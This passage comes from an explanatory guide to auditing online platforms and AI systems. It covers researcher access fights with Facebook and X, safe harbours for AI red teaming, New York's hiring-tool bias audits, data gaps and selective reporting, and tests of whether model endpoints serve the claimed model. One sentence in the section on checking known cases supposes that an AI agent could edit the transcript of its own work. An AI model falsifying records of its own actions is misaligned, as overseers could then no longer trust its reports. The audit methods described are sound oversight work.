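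AlgorithmWatch says Facebook warned of "more formal engagement" if the group did not resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue, ended the project on 13 July 2021 and deleted the data. Facebook told the Daily Caller News Foundation that it had not threatened to sue and had been looking for a way to continue the project without violating users' privacy.

Facebook went further with the Ad Observatory and disabled the researchers' accounts. It had objected before the extension launched in 2020, and that October it gave the researchers 45 days to stop. Clark (2021) argued for the company in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* that the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected usernames and profile links from people who had not installed it. The researchers replied in NYU Tandon's *We research misinformation on Facebook,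 it just disabled our accounts* that they collected identifying information only about advertisers. Both sides may be describing the same data, since advertisers also have names and profiles.

Clark also linked the ban to Facebook's privacy obligations under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban* reported that Facebook soon corrected this, saying the researchers had broken Facebook's own privacy terms, which it had written in response to the order. Samuel Levine, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, still objected to the original statement, writing to Facebook that the order did not stop the company from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

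The Markup reported that Facebook closed the researchers' personal accounts, which they needed to use its public research tools. The ban did not affect the extension. Cybersecurity for Democracy, the NYU group behind the project, still lists both the Ad Observatory and the extension on its website.

Facebook had offered the researchers its own data on ad targeting in the 2020 election, which Clark called more comprehensive than theirs. But an auditor can't use a company's data to check whether that data is complete. AlgorithmWatch points out that almost half of the British ads in Facebook's public library disappeared a few days before the UK's December 2019 general election.

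A company can also block an audit just by changing its website. Nieman Lab (2019) reported that Facebook had urged ProPublica to shut down an earlier tool for collecting political advertisements, and then made a change that broke the tool. The Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail* took it over and soon had it working again, but a gap in the data may ruin an audit that measures change over time.

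X sued CCDH, partly over a 2023 report in which the nonprofit estimated that ten accounts X had reinstated after bans could earn the company up to $19 million a year from advertising. CCDH had used a scraping tool to collect 9,615 public posts from those accounts, although the terms it accepted when it joined the site in 2019 prohibited scraping. X also accused CCDH of using another nonprofit's login to reach data held by an analytics company.

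X sued for breach of contract and computer misuse, among other claims, but not for defamation. It said that CCDH's publications had cost it at least tens of millions of dollars in advertising. The judge wrote in *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech".

The contract claim failed because the losses X claimed came from what CCDH had published, and CCDH could not have foreseen them when it accepted the terms in 2019. The computer misuse claim failed because the cost of X's internal investigation was not the kind of technological harm the law covers.

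The ruling gives researchers limited protection. The judge did not rule that a researcher may ignore a ban on scraping, and he distinguished CCDH's small-scale scraping from large commercial scraping that could overload a company's servers. In the blog post *Court Says Twitter Misused Litigation to Punish Defendants for Their Speech*, the law professor Eric Goldman agreed with the result but found parts of the reasoning confusing, and doubted that another judge would reach the same conclusion on different facts.

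X appealed. The judges seemed sceptical of its case at the hearing in autumn 2026, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. No ruling had been reported by early December.

Even a weak lawsuit can be expensive to defend. Media Matters says it has spent millions of dollars fighting X, and Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reported that an appeals court had lifted an order blocking X's cases in Ireland and Singapore. A university might be able to afford this, but a small nonprofit may stop before anyone sues, as AlgorithmWatch did. European law now gives some researchers the right to request public data from large platforms, though X refused a request from AlgorithmWatch in 2025.

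### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a company's promise, made in advance, not to punish researchers who follow certain rules. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed one for AI in 2024, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* summarises it. The company would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith research, even when the findings embarrassed the company. In return, researchers would protect people's privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the service.

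Researchers' accounts need protection because a researcher testing a chatbot's safeguards looks much like someone trying to misuse it. An automated system may suspend her account before any human has considered her purpose. The proposal would therefore let independent bodies approve researchers in advance and let researchers appeal suspensions.

Some companies already run access programmes for outside researchers but choose who takes part. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that less established researchers fear losing their accounts, and perhaps their chances of a job at the company, if they test without permission.

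Longpre and others followed this in 2025 with a proposal for handling flaws that researchers find. They called for a standard report form, company programmes that accept reports of more than security bugs and include a safe harbour, and a shared system for sending reports to every company whose products might have the same flaw.

Companies have been slow to adopt safe harbours. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes an assessment, made for the 2024 proposal, which found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, released a standard safe harbour for AI research. It helps only at companies that adopt it, so before starting, a researcher still has to check whether each company's current policy covers biased or harmful output as well as security flaws, and whether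 it protects her from losing her account as well as from lawsuits.

A company that agrees not to sue researchers can give up only its own claims. NTIA lists copyright among the legal risks researchers face, and a copyright owner outside the agreement could still sue.

A safe harbour also does not give the researcher any records. It would let her send a chatbot 10,000 messages written as if by people in crisis without fear of losing her account, but she still could not read the conversations of real people in crisis, which are in the company's logs.

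## Using the company's historical records

Under Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, employers that use software to screen job applicants must have an auditor examine records of this kind. An employer or employment agency may not use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants about the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

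### The New York rules

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) makes historical data the default evidence for an audit. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The employer is responsible for making sure the audit happens, but the vendor that sells the tool can arrange it and pool records from several customers for the auditor.

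An employer can rely on an audit that pools several companies' records if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The rules don't set a minimum contribution or require the companies to be hiring for similar jobs, so in principle a bank could post an audit based mostly on warehouse applicants.

An employer may use test data only if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, such as when it is trying a tool for the first time. The published summary must then explain why the auditor did not use historical data and where the test data came from.

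Many applicants decline to state their race or sex. Software can guess a person's race from a name and address, but the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), does not allow inferred demographics in a bias audit. The ban is defensible, since Zaccour and colleagues cite research that found such guesses unreliable for measuring disparities. But the guidance seems to let an employer that has never asked for demographic information use test data instead, which gives employers a reason not to ask.

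The auditor leaves applicants of unknown race or sex out of the calculations, and the employer publishes their number in the summary. She may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary includes her reason, the number of applicants in the group and their selection rate. If she uses records from only one region or period, she should explain why in the audit.

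The 2% limit depends on a group's share of the data, not its size. In one of the city's examples, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Four of them (2.4%) are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, so the auditor has to include them even though one man's result changes the group's rate by 25 percentage points. In an audit of 100,000 people, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is easily large enough for a reliable estimate.

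The department has not defined "statistically significant". Statisticians normally use the term for a single result, not a whole audit, and usually apply the 5% limit on false positives. In the culture-fit example, the city's own illustration of an audit with historical data, 50 of 92 men and 34 of 76 women score above the median, so the impact ratio for women is 0.82. A tool that treated men and women alike would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five, so the comparison by sex would fail the usual test. The department leaves the decision to the auditor, and it has set no standard for test data either.

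### When most applicants leave the race question blank

Suppose 10,000 people apply through a tool and only 4,000 state their race. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume every applicant is either black or white.

White applicants who stated their race: 1,500 of 3,000 selected = 50%

Black applicants who stated their race: 450 of 1,000 selected = 45%

Published impact ratio: 45% ÷ 50% = 0.90

The ratio is comfortably above 0.8, but it describes only 40% of the applicants. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a formula for how far the missing answers could move a group's selection rate. If n people are known to belong to the group, the tool selected s of them, and x applicants did not answer, then:

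s ÷ (n + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

For black applicants, the lower limit is 450 ÷ 7,000, or 6%, and the upper limit is 6,450 ÷ 7,000, or 92%. If the rate for white applicants is still 50%, the lower limit would give an impact ratio of 0.13.

These limits are so wide because the formula allows for the possibility that all 6,000 people who didn't answer are black, which Gerchick and colleagues accept is unlikely. A milder assumption can still change the conclusion. Suppose the 6,000 have the same racial mix as the people who answered, with 4,500 white and 1,500 black applicants, and the tool selected 2,175 of these white applicants (48%) and 525 of these black applicants (35%).

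Black applicants: (450 + 525) ÷ 2,500 = 39%

White applicants: (1,500 + 2,175) ÷ 7,500 = 49%

Impact ratio: 39% ÷ 49% = 0.796

The tool now falls just below 0.8, and readers can't rule this out from the published table. The employer has to publish the figure of 6,000 but not how many of those people the tool selected. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing that too. Readers would then know that the published ratio was a poor guide if the selection rate for people who didn't answer was very different from the rate for everyone else.

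Missing answers are common. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and November 2024, and 83% of them lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In several, far more applicants had missing information than complete information. The researchers applied their formula to the audits that reported how many applicants had missing information, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the people who didn't answer had the same demographic mix as those who did.

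### What employers have posted

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching for audits as a job applicant might, and Wright and colleagues checked what the students found. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice telling applicants about the tool.

A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer may not use such a tool or may use it in a way the law doesn't cover. The law applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions, including those of human staff. Employers decide for themselves whether their hiring meets this test, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count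 only the employers that comply. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers wrote to them, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Employers also have a reason not to post a bad result. The law sets no passing score and doesn't require an employer to stop using a biased tool, but applicants or federal regulators could use a low impact ratio as evidence in a discrimination case. The largest fine for failing to post is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case can cost much more. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it.

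Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues analysed were below 0.8. We would expect so few if employers were holding back bad results, but this doesn't prove that they were. In the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues put together, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Low ratios could still be rare overall in that collection, because a full audit covers more than 20 groups and a single low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%.

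Gerchick and colleagues found that 75% of audit reports used historical data and 16% used test data. They couldn't tell which the other 9% used. One audit used a random number generator to invent the applicants' scores, so its data couldn't show how the tool scores people. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses, so readers couldn't tell how much of the pooled data came from each company.

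In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit that called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", as reported in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, whereas the city's department had found one.

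The department had relied on complaints and received only two in two years, according to the blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Some people who tried to complain may not have got through, since only 3 of the Comptroller's 12 test calls reached the right place. But complaints were likely to be rare anyway, because an applicant usually can't tell whether a tool scored her, let alone whether the law covers it.

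The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DCI conducts bias audits under the law, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.) In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the New York City Council has since required a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools, including automated hiring tools, affect employees.

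### How incomplete records mislead an auditor

New York's experience shows that company records often have gaps, but it doesn't show how much harm the gaps do, because nobody knows what the complete records would have shown. Zaccour and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating audits with complete data that they could damage on purpose.

The researchers used two public datasets. One covers 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia, and a model predicted who would reoffend within three years. The other contains 221,702 census survey records from New York State, and a model predicted who had public health insurance. In each case, the imaginary company trained its model on 70% of the records, and the imaginary auditor used the other 30% to check for a racial gap. The researchers repeated this with 100 random splits of the data.

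For the parole model, the auditor compared how often it predicted that black and white people would reoffend. For the insurance model, she measured the racial gap in how often it was right about people who had public insurance and the gap in how often it was wrong about people who didn't, then averaged the two. The researchers also created versions of each case with a very large racial gap to see whether the auditor would at least notice extreme bias.

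They tested three kinds of access, each with some precedent.

| What the auditor receives | How she measures the gap | Comparable real audit |
|---|---|---|
| Totals of right and wrong predictions for each group | Calculates it from the totals | A Dutch human rights body's 2021 investigation of a childcare benefit fraud system |
| One record per person, with the model's prediction or a way to query the model | Calculates it from the records | ProPublica's audit of COMPAS |
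| One record per person without predictions, plus the type of model and its settings | Retrains the model on some of the records and tests it on the rest | A French nonprofit's 2023 audit of a family benefit fraud system |

The researchers then degraded the data in five ways: they cut the sample size, removed whole fields, deleted values for only one racial group, added random noise to the totals, and replaced the real records with synthetic ones.

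An auditor who uses a small sample can be wrong about which group a model disadvantages. The true gap in the parole case was −0.07, meaning that the model disadvantaged black people by 7 percentage points. With samples of 1,000 people, more than 10% of the estimates had the wrong sign, so the auditor would have concluded that the model disadvantaged white people. With samples of 500, 25% did. The standard formula for sampling error would give about 1% and 5%. The researchers also retrained the model for each split and resampled the data, which both add variation, so an auditor examining one fixed model would probably get the sign wrong less often. When the gap was large, the sign was very unlikely to be wrong, but estimates from small samples could still be far from its true size.

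**Missing fields.** Removing a few of a model's least important fields made little difference to the estimates. The parole estimates became unreliable after the researchers had removed five to seven of these fields, and the insurance estimates after two or three. But running the model with just one important field missing could mislead the auditor. When the true gap was large, missing fields made it look smaller, and the auditor could fail to detect it.

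This problem arises only if the auditor has to produce the predictions herself from incomplete records. If the company includes its model's predictions from the full records, removing fields does not change the measured gap. The auditor often doesn't know which inputs the model uses, so she may not realise that an important one is missing.

To test the effect of values missing for one group, the researchers deleted between 1% and 60% of the values in the five most important fields, but only for black people in the parole data and for the combined black and Native American group in the insurance data. This made the model look biased when it was treating the groups about equally, and slightly less biased than it was when it was heavily biased. Even with 1% of values missing, only 72% of the estimates fell within the range that the complete data gave, and only 25% did if the auditor had to retrain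 the model. Many of the estimates outside the range would still have led the auditor to the right conclusion.

An auditor who had to retrain the model did about as well as one who had its predictions, when both had the same number of people left to test. But retraining used up 70% of her records. In the parole case, she would have needed about 160% more data to get close to the original result. She would also need accurate information about the model's type and settings, and a company that won't share predictions may not share that information either.

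Software can generate synthetic data, which are records of invented people that follow the statistical patterns in real records. Companies may prefer to share these because no record belongs to a real person. Zaccour and colleagues tried four generators, and each hid some or all of the racial gap in the model's treatment of people. Data from one, PrivBayes, suggested that the model treated the groups equally no matter how large the true gap was. Data from the other three showed some of the difference between mild and extreme bias but understated both, and in the extreme cases none of the estimates overlapped with the correct range. An auditor could use synthetic records to write and test her code before the real ones arrive, but she shouldn't use them to measure a disparity.

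### Totals with privacy noise

Adding noise to group totals worked much better. The researchers used differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal very little about whether any one person is in the data. A number called ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. The maximum factor is 1.65 at ε = 0.5 and 1.05 at ε = 0.05.

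The typical noise in each count is about 1.4 ÷ ε, which is 3 people at ε = 0.5 and 28 people at ε = 0.05. Suppose a tool selected 450 women and rejected 550. At ε = 0.5, the company might report 453 and 545, which would change the selection rate from 45.0% to 45.4%. At ε = 0.05, it might report 478 and 522, for a rate of 47.8%. The same noise would make the figures for a group of 40 people meaningless.

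Zaccour and colleagues found that totals from more than 5,000 people remained reliable at ε = 0.05, while totals from 1,000 people needed an ε of about 0.5. Many estimates from 1,000 people still fell outside the range for the complete data, but they were very unlikely to lead the auditor to the wrong conclusion. The researchers consider noisy totals suitable for routine public release.

Noisy totals can't fully replace individual records. They show whether two groups have different selection rates but not why, and the auditor can't compare applicants with the same qualifications unless the company produces new totals. Each new set also weakens the privacy protection, because the ε values add up when the same people appear in several releases. An auditor who wants results by sex, by race and by the two combined can limit this loss by requesting only the combined table and adding up its rows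 to get the rest.

The auditor's task was also easier in the simulations than it would be in a real audit. She knew everyone's race and whether each prediction was correct, and she usually faced one kind of damage at a time. An employer's records often lack applicants' race, as the New York audits show, and they can't show how well a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

### What to ask for

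An auditor who wants to measure selection rates can start with the requests below. Answering most of them would reveal little or nothing about individual applicants, so a company can't easily refuse those on privacy grounds.

| Request | Privacy cost | Least revealing form that still works |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size: the number of people selected and rejected in each group | Low, except that very small counts can identify someone | Totals with privacy noise, along with the value of ε |
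| Fields: the tool's output, the employer's decision, and each applicant's race, sex and qualifications | High, because a detailed record can identify a person without a name | Noisy totals for selection rates; for anything more detailed, records without names or minor fields, but with the original outputs |
| Time window: when each decision was made | Moderate, because an exact date can help to identify an applicant | The month or quarter |
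| Missing data: how often each field is blank, for each group | Low | Percentages, and the selection rate for people of unknown race or sex |
| Model version: which version and cut-off score applied to each decision | None for applicants, though the company may consider it a trade secret | A version label, the dates of any changes, and the cut-off scores |
| Selection of records: how the company chose what to hand over | Almost none | The written rule, and the number of records removed at each step |

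The sample has to be large enough for the smallest group that the auditor cares about, not just in total. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each of two groups is:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the typical selection rate and d is the smallest gap she wants to detect. With this many people, she has about an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if a gap of that size exists. If the tool selects about half of all applicants, she needs roughly 800 people in each group to detect a gap of 7 percentage points, and 10,000 in each to detect a gap of 2 points. She can give the company this calculation to justify the size of her request. The calculation also shows a company with only 50 applicants from a particular group that an audit of its own records can reveal little about them.

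The original outputs are the most important field in the records. If the company includes them, it can leave out other fields without distorting the selection rates. The auditor should still ask for a list of every input the model uses. The list contains no personal data, and she can use it to see what is missing from the records she receives.

She also needs to know the cut-off score the employer applied. Gerchick and colleagues point out that employers set their own thresholds, which New York's comparison with the median doesn't take into account. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group score above the median. The impact ratio by New York's method is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 200 scorers, of whom 130 are men and 70 are women, the ratio for interviews is 7% ÷ 13%, or 0.54.

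The records need to come from the period when the audited version of the model was in use, because combining versions can hide a recent problem. Suppose a vendor updates its tool in July, and 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply in each half of the year. The tool selects 40% of men throughout, but its selection rate for women falls from 38% to 30% after the update. Over the whole year it selects 34% of women, for an impact ratio of 0.85, but the ratio for the version now in use is 0.75. When Gerchick and colleagues compared audits from 2023 and 2024, they often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed because they didn't have version numbers.

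Finally, the auditor needs to know how the company narrowed all its records down to the ones it handed over. The company might report that 12,000 people applied, that it removed 1,500 who withdrew and 2,500 with incomplete forms, and that 8,000 remain. If incomplete forms came mostly from one group, she can also ask for the totals for those 2,500 people. Such counts can reveal that records were left out by accident, but they may not reveal deliberate omissions.

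## Checking for selected records and altered systems

A written rule for selecting records helps only if the company followed it. Suppose a company gives an auditor the records of 8,000 applicants, and the auditor learns that another 1,000 people applied, most of them women whom the tool rejected. The export software may have dropped every application sent from one website, which would be an honest error. The company may have sent genuine records but only from the months in which its figures looked best, which would be convenient selection. Or someone may have deleted the women's records, which would be deliberate deception.

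Missing records make the impact ratio equally wrong whether the company left them out by mistake or deleted them on purpose. The auditor can often show that records are missing without knowing why, but the reason matters. A company that made a mistake will probably fix the file when she points out the gap, while one that deleted records may have altered other evidence too. To judge which happened, she can look at who benefits from the gap, whether the company disclosed it, and how it responds when she asks about it.

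### Facebook's faulty dataset

Social Science One, a research consortium, hosted a Facebook dataset for academics. The dataset covered every link shared publicly at least 100 times since January 2017, with counts of views, clicks, shares and reactions. On 10 September 2021 Facebook announced that the American data left out everyone whose political leaning the company could not detect, about half of its US users. Feinberg reported that researchers had been using the data for two years.

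Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the flaw by comparing the dataset with information Facebook had released in August about top posts, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*. A Facebook spokeswoman blamed a technical error and said the company had itself told the affected partners about it.

Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in an *Addendum* to their earlier research note, reran their own analysis on the corrected data. They had been estimating how many of the clicks on Facebook went to fake news, and they had a second source, a representative panel run by the audience research company Nielsen. Their figures for December 2018 were:

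| Source | Share of clicks going to fake news |
|---|---|
| Nielsen panel, all links | 2.5% |
| Nielsen panel, only links in Facebook's dataset | 7% |
| Facebook's dataset, as first supplied | 10% |
| Facebook's dataset, corrected | 7% |

The error made Facebook look worse than it was, at least on this measure, so deliberate deception seems unlikely. The 100-share rule, which Facebook had disclosed, distorted the figure more than the error did. People who see fake news are more likely to share it publicly, so a dataset of widely shared links overrepresents it.

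Allen and colleagues noticed the gap between 10% and 7% before Facebook announced anything. One possible explanation was that the two sources covered phones and computers differently, but in hindsight the missing users probably accounted for it. An auditor who gets two different figures for the same quantity can usually think of an innocent explanation, and it is worth asking the company for data to test it.

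She can also check whether the records include cases she already knows about, such as test applications she submitted herself, applicants who kept their confirmation emails, or transcripts donated by users. If a company has left out 10% of its records at random, an auditor with 30 known cases has a 96% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96). But if the company has left out only older applicants and all her known cases involve young ones, she will find nothing missing. The check also confirms only that a record exists, not that its contents are true. For example, if an AI agent can edit the transcript of its own work, the record may be false even if everyone at the company is honest.

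### Genuine results, conveniently chosen

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that technology companies can mislead people without fraud by publishing favourable research and keeping the rest private. In one example, Facebook employees published a paper reporting that hate speech fell substantially after the platform banned several key accounts. Hate speech was already falling across all platforms after a peak during the 2020 protests, so some of the fall might have happened without the bans.

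Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed, and they doubt that the measure studied here was the first one the company tried. They are guessing, since they can't see the company's files. But if a company tries 20 useless measures and publishes any result that is significant at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of having something to publish (1 − 0.95^20).

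They also found that researchers had applied different standards to favorable and unfavorable results. In one study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta, Facebook's parent company, accepted results with a p-value below 0.1. In the 2020 election research, leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% reduction in votes for Trump. The p-value rose from 0.015 to 0.076 after a correction for testing many outcomes, so the researchers treated the result as not significant. The correction was good practice, but the looser standard for benefits was a problem.

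An auditor can ask for a list of every analysis the company ran on a question, including the ones it abandoned. A company that left some off would be making a false statement rather than just choosing what to show. Zaccour and colleagues warn of a similar tactic with raw data, in which an organisation claims credit for cooperating while handing over poor-quality records that hide disparities better records would reveal.

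### The dispute over the 2020 election study

Records can be complete and accurate but come from an unusual period. In 2023 the journal *Science* published a study of Facebook's news feed during the 2020 US election. Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its authors, but had no right to approve it before publication.

From 24 September to 23 December 2020, the researchers gave a random group of users a feed with the newest posts first and compared it with the usual algorithm-ranked feed. Untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithm-ranked feed than of the newest-first feed. The researchers concluded that social media algorithms may not be the root cause of trends such as growing political polarisation.

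But Meta changed the algorithm during the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that Meta had introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. Using the same Facebook dataset of shared links, they estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021.

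A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Set the untrustworthy share of the newest-first feed at 100, and suppose the measures cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment:

Algorithmic feed as measured: 100 × (1 − 0.409) = 59

Algorithmic feed without the measures: 59 ÷ 0.76 = 78

The algorithmic feed would still show less untrustworthy content, but its advantage would shrink from 41% to 22%. The real correction is probably smaller, because almost six weeks of the experiment came before 3 November. The two studies also defined untrustworthy content differently, and Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge in election misinformation may have affected their estimate.

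Meta told *Science*'s editor, Holden Thorp, that it had been forthcoming about the measures, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Meta had discussed them publicly in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021), which describes them as responses to signals such as spikes in reported content and says that many stayed in place until the inauguration in January.

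The original researchers replied that their results compared the newest-first feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and that readers should not apply them to other periods. They stood by their conclusions and noted that their paper had warned a different ranking system might give different results. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely.

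Thorp decided that the paper needed no correction, but published an editorial to inform readers of the concerns. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* quotes the *Wall Street Journal* as reporting that Meta had cited the study to support its position that Facebook does not polarise Americans.

In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) agreed that companies have too much power over access to data, but rejected the charge that the research had let industry partners control how variables were coded. Their critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón et al.* that none of the original publications had explicitly mentioned the break-glass measures. This is compatible with Meta's account, since Meta could have told the researchers about the measures even if the publications didn't mention them.

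Nobody has shown that Meta changed the feed because of the study, and the election gave it an obvious other reason to do so. Bagchi and colleagues say only that a company could conceivably make changes because of a study if it knew researchers were studying it. The study's researchers had registered their plans in advance, but platforms do not register changes to their algorithms, and the timing of most of the 63 measures is still not public. To avoid the same dispute, an auditor can ask for a dated list of all changes from some months before the study to some months after it.

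### How a product differs from its API

Auditors often test a model through its API (application programming interface), which lets a program send messages to the model and collect the replies. Most people instead use an app or a website, which can behave differently from the API even if the underlying model is the same.

The company's system prompt, filters and routing rules may apply only to the app, because API customers can often write their own system prompt or leave it blank, and they typically choose a model by name. The app may also have a memory feature that adds notes from a user's earlier conversations to each new one. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for six months may therefore get a reply that a test from a new account would not produce.

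Either version can also change without notice. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) says this can happen when a model is trained further or when the software that runs it is updated.

An auditor who finds 4 unsafe replies to 200 messages sent through the API can't assume that the app has the same rate. She can send the same messages through both on the same day and compare the results. If the rates differ, she will probably need the company's help to identify the component responsible. To catch an update made during the audit, she can resend 20 of the messages every few days, recording the date, model name and settings each time.

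### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

A company can also choose which version outsiders test. On LMArena's public leaderboard, people compare the replies of two models and vote for the one they prefer. When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick. The announcement, which Willison reproduced, attributed the score to "an experimental chat version".

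The version of Maverick that Meta entered on LMArena's leaderboard ranked second, but it was not the version Meta had released for anyone to download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and changed its policies. A social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put the downloadable version in 32nd place.

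A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was a chat-optimised version that also did well on LMArena, according to All Global News' *Meta's Maverick AI Model Performance*. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said in January 2026 that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder, which also reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

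Meta's LMArena entry falls somewhere between convenient selection and deception. Meta disclosed that the entry was experimental, but a reader could easily have missed the disclosure or assumed that the released model would perform about as well. LMArena could check this by putting the ordinary version through the same test, because Meta had released it. Outsiders could not have done this with a model available only through the company's own servers.

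### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

An endpoint is an address where programs send queries to a particular model. Several companies may run endpoints for the same openly released model, and some cut costs by storing its weights at lower precision, a technique called quantization. Gao and colleagues developed a statistical test for whether an endpoint behaves like the original model.

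The auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a reference copy of the model, and collects several replies to each prompt from both. Identical copies can answer the same prompt differently, so she compares the two sets of replies as a whole.

For any two replies to the same prompt, she counts the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word). She then takes three averages: A for pairs of replies from the reference model, B for pairs from the endpoint, and C for pairs with one reply from each. Apart from scaling, the test statistic is:

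A + B − 2C

If the models are the same, the three averages should be about equal and the statistic close to zero, as in 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0. If the endpoint's replies resemble one another more than they resemble the reference model's, she might get 12 + 16 − (2 × 11) = 6. This statistic is a version of the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions.

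To find out whether a statistic of 6 is larger than chance would produce, she can pool the two collections, split them at random and recalculate the statistic, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the splits give a statistic of at least 6, she rejects the hypothesis that the models are the same.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered themselves, using 250 replies from each source (10 for each of 25 prompts). Across several quantized versions and a watermarked one, whose text carries a hidden statistical pattern, the median detection rate was 77.4%. The test was much weaker against a version stored at 16-bit precision instead of 32-bit. In a harder setting, they compared characters because different models divide text into different tokens. There, the test always detected a switch to a different model, except between some Llama models, where the rate was about 75%.

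They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each test cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and all of Together AI's passed. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, had co-founded Together AI, though the paper states that they did not share the results with any provider before publication.

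A failed test shows that an endpoint is different, not that it is worse or that anyone lied. The size of the test statistic was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on a coding test. The test also wouldn't be much use for comparing an app with an API, because a different system prompt would probably make it fail even if the weights were identical.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and combined it with fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its characteristic replies. The researchers tested eight model configurations from three services, using questions on mathematics, science and safety. The two methods gave broadly consistent results. For instance, both suggested that a model one service sold as GPT-5 did not match the official model.

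The researchers caution that passing the test does not certify that a service is honest, because the test covers only the prompts they sent. A service could pass on mathematics questions and still send other requests to a cheaper model.

Both studies also needed a trustworthy reference. Anyone with enough computing power can produce one for an open model by running the weights. For a closed model, the reference is the company's official endpoint, so an auditor can detect a dishonest reseller but not a developer that gives everyone something other than what it describes. An auditor can also check for changes over time by using an earlier sample from the same endpoint as the reference, but only if she collected it before the question arose.

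### When a company answers auditors differently

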